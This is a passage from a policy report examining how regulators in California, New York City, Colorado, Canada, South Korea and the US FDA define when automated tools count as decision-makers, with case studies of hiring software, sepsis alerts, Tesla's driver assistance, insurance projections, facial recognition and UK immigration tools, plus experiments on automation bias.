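Earlier versions were much broader. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency kept this wording, which would have covered most ranking tools, in its formal proposal that November, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024). In the final text, it dropped "facilitate" and kept "replace". Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*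 reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the industry, and that the final text reflects such concerns.

The agency's replies to public comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, record the dispute over this change. Critics objected that the new definition exempts systems in which a human has "even glancing involvement", although people tend to over-rely on automation. They added that businesses had used the same strategy to get around New York City's hiring law. Some business commenters wanted an even narrower rule. One proposal would have covered only systems that make final decisions using machine learning. Another would have let a qualified reviewer check outputs "when appropriate" instead of examining each one. The agency rejected these proposals too.

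The agency told critics that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It also replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", because using covered technology without meeting the requirements would violate the law. The first reply gives the agency a basis for challenging a recruiter who spends four seconds on each application. The second is weaker, because a business that wrongly concludes its recruiters are involved will not send applicants the required notice, so the people with the most reason to complain may never learn about the system.

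There is no enforcement record yet to settle this. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it (Mayer Brown, 2026).

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-studied of these laws, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. That seems to include a program that ranks applicants for a recruiter. The *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. Enforcement began in July 2023.

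The department narrowed this phrase in its implementing rule, which it revised after two public hearings, according to CIO Dive. The final rule covers employers only if they rely solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement.

For example, an employer might give the tool's score a weight of 40%, and a recruiter's reading of the CV and an interview 30% each. The tool is covered because its score counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the tool is no longer covered, although it still has a large effect on who gets the job. Most recruiters do not use explicit weights, so an outsider would have trouble checking an employer's claim about how much the score counts.

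*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers did under this rule. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of these employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 transparency notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers with openings in New York City.

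These counts do not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer may not use such a tool, or may use one that it considers outside the rule. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report where they could not find it, or be withholding a damaging report. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, in which an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was exempt or in breach.

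The number of employers in scope is unknown. If all 14 that published audits were in scope, and the students missed no other audits, the total could be anywhere from 14 to 267, which would put the compliance rate anywhere from 100% down to 5%. Searching more websites would not narrow this range, because the missing information is which tools the employers use and how much weight they give them.

Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 used this discretion to say the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools, although that alone does not exempt them. Some of these claims may be strategic relabeling, but they could also reflect honest confusion about an awkward definition.

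There are stronger signs that employers withheld bad results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, if not most, fail this test. Some had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor ratio could help somebody sue the employer for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

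The number of published audits has grown. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding public audit results from five companies. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits that were public by early November 2024. More audits make the tools easier to study, but they do not show how many employers should have published one.

The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the agency's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers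 disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

The gap between 17 and 1 suggests that the agency missed a lot even in the evidence it had. But the 17 cases are only potential breaches, so the audit does not provide a compliance rate. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. To resolve null compliance, the agency would have to ask employers which tools they use and how, instead of waiting for complaints from applicants who may not know that a program scored them.

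### Colorado's "material influence"

Colorado's 2024 AI act, since replaced, regulated systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. This test was broader than the word "substantial" suggests, because the act's definition included any AI output that assisted a decision and could alter the outcome.

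The act never took effect. Industry criticized it, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The new law covers technology that people use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". A vendor would struggle to argue that ranking is only advice. However, the law excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. This resembles the distinction between organising and evaluating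 in the Article 6(3) exemption, and it gives a vendor a similar reason to relabel its ranking as a summary.

Human review does not exempt a system from the Colorado law, as it can in California. A rejected applicant can demand human review afterwards, where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must then consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

A developer's duties still depend partly on how it describes its product. The developer must give deployers documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or sold the system for. The law also excludes chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits such use. The prohibition alone does not exclude a chatbot, which matches the European Commission's position on terms of service.

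The main uncertainty is when an output counts as trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposes two standards. Under both, the state would presume that a score or ranking materially influenced a decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker sees it before or during the decision, and the outcome is consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence. This would partly solve New York's problem, because a company known to use such a tool could no longer benefit from the lack of evidence about its internal process.

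Different evidence would satisfy the two standards. Suppose a recruiter sees that the program has scored an applicant 41 out of 100, reads the CV, finds the experience thin and rejects the applicant. Under the first standard, the employer's best evidence would be that the recruiter had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score, or had applied a documented cut-off that determined the outcome. Under the second, the employer could show that a qualified recruiter with authority to decide had reviewed substantial other information, and that the rejection was consistent with it.

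The second standard would be much easier to meet. Most CVs contain something that supports a rejection, and a recruiter who has just seen a score of 41 may be more likely to notice it. The standard also treats a factor as trivial when it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when other factors played a significantly larger role. This would bring back the word "substantial" from the 2024 act with a much narrower meaning.

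An interim draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption, arguing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute. Technology and banking groups also asked for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two allies pressed for stronger rules.

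Workday, which faces a lawsuit over its own screening tools, favours a "controlling" factor test, which is narrower than either Colorado standard. In the New York example, a score with a weight of 40% counts for more than either the CV or the interview. The score is plainly not trivial, and most people would call it substantial, but a vendor could say that it does not control the decision because the two human judgements together outweigh it. A law with this test would exempt a tool that affects thousands of applicants, as long as the tool rarely settles a case by itself.

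Colorado's new law has a broad trigger, but only the state's attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties and consumer rights, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Broad triggers in Canada and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the broadest wording of these rules. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Calling a tool advisory does not take it outside this definition, because giving advice is a way of assisting.

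Canada's directive binds only federal institutions, and its duties increase with the system's expected impact. At the lower two of four impact levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision. The directive can cover a broad range of systems partly because the duties for low-impact systems are light. Tying duties to impact also changes the incentive to relabel, since an institution that cannot deny having an automated system can still try to describe its impact as low.

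South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" systems. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) summarises the government's two-step draft test. The system must operate in one of ten areas, including "decision-making and evaluations" that materially affect people's rights, such as hiring. It must also be likely to have a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to put them at risk.

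Neither step, as the firm describes them, exempts a system because a person makes the final decision. The reference to evaluations suggests that a ranking tool could count as high-impact even if it decides nothing, and human oversight is one of the duties for high-impact systems. But the second step also covers the context of use, so a company could argue that a recruiter's final say makes the risk insignificant. The draft doesn't settle how strong that argument is. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, according to the firm's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025).

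### One ranking tool under each trigger

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications and a program scores each from 0 to 100. The recruiter sees all the scores, reads the CVs of the top 20 and may invite anyone, but nearly always invites people from the top 10. The manual describes the scores as advisory.

The vendor's best argument is that a human makes every decision. This is plausible for the 20 applicants whose CVs the recruiter reads. For the other 180, the recruiter sees only the score, so even the laws with narrow triggers may apply. The table runs roughly from the narrowest wording to the broadest. Its answers are interpretations of that wording, since no court or regulator has ruled on this example.

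| Trigger | The 20 whose CVs the recruiter reads | The 180 whose CVs nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: "solely" automated | Uncertain; depends on how strongly the recruiter draws on the score | Probably covered |
| California: "replace" or "substantially replace" | Probably not covered, if the recruiter analyses the score and the CV | Probably covered, because nobody considered other relevant information |
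| Workday's proposal: "controlling" factor | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Covered if the score has more weight than any other criterion | Covered, because the score was the only factor |
| Colorado's 2024 act, never in effect: "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado from January 2027: "materially influence" | Presumed covered under the August proposals if the outcome matches the score; the employer may rebut this | Covered |
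| South Korea: "high-impact" AI, under the 2025 draft test | Probably covered, unless the recruiter's role makes the risk insignificant | Probably covered |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" | Covered if a federal institution uses the tool for a decision within the directive's scope | Same |

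## How have advisory labels worked in medicine, driving, insurance, policing and immigration?

Organisations described automated systems as advisory long before legislators wrote laws about AI. Hospitals, a carmaker, a health insurer, police departments and an immigration ministry have each presented automated output as help for a human decision-maker. The evidence about the results is uneven. California has ruled against the carmaker, while the evidence about the insurer and the ministry still consists mostly of allegations.

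*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes three ways the law can reward an organisation for putting a person into an automated process. The person may take the system outside a costly regulation, which the paper calls regulatory arbitrage. The person may absorb the blame for harm, since a physician who follows a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic program is more likely to be liable than its developer. In the United States, the person also makes it harder to challenge a government decision for lack of proper procedure. Teachers in Houston won such a challenge against a secret algorithm that rated their work.

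These rewards don't depend on whether the person catches errors. Crootof and colleagues note that a person needs only "enough nominal control" to take the blame. The maker of IDx-DR, one of the few medical systems that diagnose without a clinician, instead carries malpractice insurance.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medical device, which can be a piece of software, often has to get it through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians decide. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

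1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a lab result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and not to rely primarily on it.

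The fourth criterion makes advisory framing a legal test of the developer's intent. Crootof and colleagues point out that the process need not require a clinician to function. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and validated it, and what is missing from a patient's record. A developer can do this without knowing whether any clinician reads the explanation, although according to the guidance, some developers may need to run usability tests.

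Better wording does not help when a decision is urgent. The agency does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure.

The FDA has twice changed which software it regulates as a device by reinterpreting the same statute. In 2022, it took the position that software was a device if it gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it produced a risk score for a specific disease. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger, describes how the agency deleted both statements on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. The agency reissued the guidance on 29 January. It announced that it would not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option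 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but it did not declare the software exempt.

The 2022 position gave developers an easy way to relabel. Suppose a program calculates that antibiotic A suits a patient best, B second and C third. The program was a device if it displayed only A but could qualify as support if it displayed all three, although the calculation was the same and a busy physician would probably prescribe A either way. Adding two lines to the screen could have let the developer avoid a review. The 2026 guidance still treats a prioritised list as support, whereas the European Commission takes a far stricter approach to hiring tools and treats a ranked list of applicants as high-risk. The FDA has also relaxed its rules for programs that display a single answer, which reduces the incentive to pad the list.

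The guidance illustrates the new policy with pairs of similar programs, including these:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still oversees it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
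| Drafts a report with a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

Most of these differences lie in the input data or the urgency, which an inspector can check. The prediction window is easier to manipulate. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance doesn't specify what period between "24 hours" and "future" is acceptable. A developer might state a one-year window for a score that physicians mainly use to decide whom to treat today.

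### Sepsis alerts

One system that used the exemption is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University built to alert staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection. According to an article by the project's team, quoted by Crootof and colleagues, the team worked closely with regulatory officials "to ensure that Sepsis Watch qualified" as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device. This is rare direct evidence that developers had a legal category in mind. But the team cooperated with regulators rather than evading them, and the quotation does not show that the system was riskier than its category implied.

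Hospitals were already using tools to detect sepsis early without FDA review when the agency authorised the first one, MedTech Dive reports. That tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, uses 22 parameters to estimate a patient's risk of having or developing sepsis within 24 hours.

Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, made a widely known model that alerts staff to possible sepsis, but it performed badly in an outside test. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient who triggers an alert has a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the hospital stay. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had ignored the analysis and tuning that the model needs before anyone uses it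 on patients.

Epic's reply is reasonable if hospitals do the tuning, but it makes each hospital responsible for work that a regulator might otherwise have checked once. The study does not show that Epic relied on the exemption, or that an FDA review would have produced a better model. It shows that human review can fail in more than one way. A clinician may follow a wrong alert, or may dismiss a real one after seeing seven false alarms.

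Under the 2026 guidance, tools like the ImmunoScore probably still count as devices, because they resemble the 24-hour heart prediction in the table. The FDA has also continued to review such tools. A record dated 30 April 2026, published by the consultancy Innolitics (2026), covers a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health that the company validated on 7,732 hospital encounters at four sites. The record describes the tool's output as insight to support clinicians' decisions, alongside standard care. So a developer can describe its product as advisory and still put it through device review.

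Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has made the best-known case for a broad exemption. According to HealthExec's *Gottlieb*, he thinks regulators should not treat AI as a medical device if it only helps clinicians make decisions. His argument has some merit, because slow reviews can keep useful tools from patients, and physicians have training and legal responsibility that most reviewers of automated advice lack. But it depends on physicians being able to supervise the software, and Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, cites a growing body of research suggesting that they are poorly prepared to do so. After the January change, the medical researchers Goodman and Morgan called for more research on how safe these tools are in use (*After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, 2026).

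General-purpose chatbots create a further problem because their makers need not intend them as clinical tools. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested two popular language models on a range of clinical scenarios and found that both readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates. In a preprint of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), they reported that the models did this even when instructed to stay within the agency's guidelines. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the result suggests that adding one does not guarantee that a product will comply.

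### Driver assistance and "Full Self-Driving"

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply to technology that can drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring it, so they do not cover Level 2 systems. Tesla classifies the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features it sells to drivers as Level 2.

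Whether a human is part of an automated process depends on how one defines the task. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which is fully automated if the task is to move the cabin, but leaves most of the deciding to the passenger if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself looks automated if the task is handling the car, but is only an assistant if the task includes watching the road, which the manufacturer has left to the driver. The driver is also convenient to blame after a crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone".

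Tesla made much more ambitious claims about the same features to buyers. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency adopted an administrative law judge's proposed decision in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge said the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

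The ruling's wording is unusually strong, since regulators can rarely prove what a company meant by a label. A driver who believes that a car drives itself may well pay less attention, which would undermine the supervision that the Level 2 classification depends on. The ruling found that the names mislead buyers, but it did not measure how often drivers pay less attention as a result or how many crashes follow.

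Tesla's defence was mainly that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Electrek treats this as an attempt to claim a statute of limitations on misleading the public. A more charitable reading is that a company has some reason to think a name is lawful if a regulator has tolerated it for a decade, though the regulator's delay does not make buyers less confused.

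The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV first gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 decided that the changes were enough to avoid suspension. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and had earlier changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that the driver must supervise. Tesla now adds the word "supervised" to the term, according to the Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

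California therefore resolved the contradiction by making Tesla tone down its advertising to match the system's classification. In principle, it could instead have asked whether a product sold as self-driving should meet the rules for self-driving cars. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act come closer to that approach, because under them sales material helps determine a system's intended purpose. But California's solution has the advantage of telling car buyers what the software can do. If it needs a driver who watches the road, "supervised" is accurate, and moving the car to a higher class would not make it able to drive alone.

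### An insurer's "guide" to length of stay

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the American public health insurance for older people. Its nH Predict program projects how many days a patient will need in post-acute care, such as in a rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth acquired naviHealth, the company behind the program, in 2020 for over $1 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as merely a guide.

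No AI law sets the threshold in this case. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises a proposed class action that patients and their families brought in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements. The word "guide" still matters, because the plaintiffs' claim is weak if doctors made the coverage decisions and consulted the projection as one piece of information, but much stronger if the projection in effect decided when coverage ended. The plaintiffs allege that it overrode physicians' judgement.

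The health news outlet STAT reported that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, an employee who granted one extra day would miss it. If it applied to an employee's average across many patients, the employee could give one patient more time but would have to make up for it with others.

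If STAT's account is correct, employees could have followed the program without automation bias. They might have thought a projection was wrong and still followed it because their managers measured them against it. Training staff to be more sceptical of algorithms would not help much in that case. A company can truthfully call the projection a "guide" in its manual and still use it as a target in staff appraisals.

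The court has not decided whether any of this happened. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order does not decide the merits, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) stresses, but it lets the plaintiffs investigate how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The documents could either support or refute UnitedHealth's description.

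The two sides were still gathering evidence in the autumn. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the defendants amend their answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth also renamed naviHealth as Home & Community Care in 2024, but nothing suggests that this changed the company's duties.

### Face matches as investigative leads

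Facial recognition software compares a photo of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. Police call such a match an investigative lead. Officers can use a lead to decide where to look, but they are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. The label lets a department use software that is known to make mistakes, since in theory no one is arrested because of a match alone.

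The Washington Post examined whether officers kept to this. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that the Post found 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without other evidence, contrary to local standards. In most cases, officers also failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and they ignored contradictory evidence, sometimes including DNA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded that officers "routinely ignore protocol".

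"Routinely" may be too strong, because the investigation does not show how common such arrests are. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, 40 agencies shared records on arrests, but 17 gave too little detail for the reporters to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Nearly two-thirds of the other 23 had made arrests without independent evidence. The share of the 40 agencies that made such arrests is therefore between 38% (15 agencies), if none of the 17 did, and 80% (32 agencies), if all of them did. These are shares of agencies, not of arrests, and they exclude departments that shared nothing.

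Some of these arrests were mistakes. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that in several cases, police put the photo of the software's match straight into a line-up for a witness. At least seven people were wrongfully arrested after these tainted line-ups. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two photos.

These checks add little real corroboration because they repeat the comparison the software has already made. The program searches a large database for the face most like the suspect's. If the real culprit is not in the database, it will probably return an innocent person who looks very similar. A witness who sees that person next to fillers who look less like the culprit is likely to choose the lookalike. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint could expose the error, because none of them depends on the person's appearance.

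Most departments declined to answer the Post's questions. Some denied that officers had arrested anyone based on AI alone, but provided no supporting documents. Others said that officers can judge whether two photos show the same person. This last defence treats the officer's comparison of the photos as the human review, so it largely concedes that officers made arrests without independent corroboration. The defence isn't absurd, because the software is sometimes right. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, and one of those people pleaded guilty.

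The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of people after facial recognition software connected them to a crime, and that many of them never learned it had been used. Defendants who do not know about a match cannot challenge it, so the dozen or so known wrongful arrests are a minimum.

A legal requirement for human review might not have helped. Crootof and colleagues describe a Colorado law that requires government agencies to provide "meaningful human review" when they use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects. The law defines this as review by trained people who have the authority to change the decision. The definition does not mention independent evidence, so an officer with the right training and rank could meet it by comparing two photos.

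### Recommendations at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a program named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, IPIC automatically picks out migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a privacy campaign group, spent a year filing freedom of information requests to learn this.

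British law provides extra safeguards for automated decisions that lack meaningful human involvement. If IPIC only recommends and a caseworker decides, the Home Office can argue that these safeguards do not apply. It can make the same argument about a second program in the dispute, which it uses in reviews of electronic monitoring.

In August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that migrants "appear to be subject" to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that the Home Office does not tell them enough to challenge the tools. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page submission also claims that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

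A nudge of this kind need not involve pressure from a manager. A screen might let a caseworker accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason to reject it. If a click takes five seconds and a reason takes five minutes, accepting 50 recommendations takes about four minutes, while rejecting them all takes more than four hours. The design may be justified, since the written reasons could help the ministry correct the program. But if caseworkers don't have to explain why they accept a recommendation, the records won't show whether they looked at the file.

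Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists annexes that include reference manuals for caseworkers and managers, a training guide and a redacted data protection assessment. These documents are good evidence of what the ministry tells its staff to do and how the screens work, but not of what caseworkers actually do. Finding that out would require the program's logs, including cases in which its recommendation was wrong.

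The Home Office has said little in public that would help outsiders test the claim that caseworkers decide. It told the regulator that IPIC is part of its "Business Rules programme", a name that sounds more like ordinary rule-based software than AI, though it may be accurate. In a separate decision on a request for documents, the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold the remaining redacted passages under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls. There is a case for withholding them, because people could use detailed criteria to avoid enforcement, but it leaves outsiders unable to test the claim.

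### Relabeling, gaps and disputes

Medicine and driving offer the best evidence of relabeling, although neither fully fits the strict definition. The Duke team set out to qualify for a lighter category, and developers could for a time have moved a program towards that category by showing three drugs instead of one. There is no proof that a particular developer did this while the danger to patients stayed the same. Tesla benefited from a modest classification while selling an ambitious product, and it kept its licence by changing its marketing. But the rule it had broken was about misleading names, so a new name was the proper remedy for that violation, even if it did nothing to make drivers more attentive.

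Police departments told officers to treat a facial recognition match as a lead, but some officers treated it as grounds for arrest. There is no sign that departments invented the label to escape a duty, and an honest department could have written the same policy. That excuse weakens over time, because a department that knows its officers make arrests without corroborating matches, and still calls a match a lead, is relying on a description it knows to be false.

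The insurance and immigration cases are disputed. Critics say that a performance target at UnitedHealth and the design of a screen at the Home Office leave staff little freedom to depart from the program's output. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case have a court order that may produce the evidence, while Privacy International has manuals and depends on a regulator to ask for the rest of the evidence.

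## Do experiments show that people catch errors in AI advice?

An advisory label protects the people affected by a system only if whoever receives the advice notices when it is wrong. Court cases and complaints rarely show how often people notice, because outsiders seldom know which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can measure this by planting errors in the advice and counting how many of them participants catch. The results vary by task, but participants often missed a large share of the errors, and long experience did not always prevent this.

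### Accepting, overlooking and rejecting

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss problems that the automation fails to flag. A recruiter makes an error of commission by rejecting a good applicant because the hiring program gave a low score, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged diploma because the program raised no warning.

People also reject good advice, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The same recruiter can follow a program's bad advice on one application and reject its good advice on the next, so an experiment has to count both mistakes to measure how much human review helps.

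The idea of automation bias comes from research on aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and explained complacency in terms of attention. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), they found that people watch a channel less closely once a machine is handling it.

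In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants worked on annotations with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This raises a concern about the FDA's exemption for decision support, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of each recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse as mixed, although the FDA claims that it does.

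*Stuck on Suggestions* also describes a strict way to measure automation bias, which is to count the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. This requires recording the person's judgement before they see the advice. Many experiments don't record this, so they can't separate errors the advice caused from errors people would have made anyway.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

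In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. These figures do not show how the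 radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. Sánchez also points out that real systems make far fewer errors than the experiment's 12 in 40, and that nobody's health depended on the answers.

Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience may have helped more here because a mark points to a specific blood vessel, which an expert can inspect, while a BI-RADS rating is a conclusion about the whole image. The groups were also very small.

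These two experiments tested errors of commission, while *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of omission. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, and again with AI six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% with it. Tools that only "highlight" or "prioritise" can therefore do a lot of harm by leaving something unflagged.

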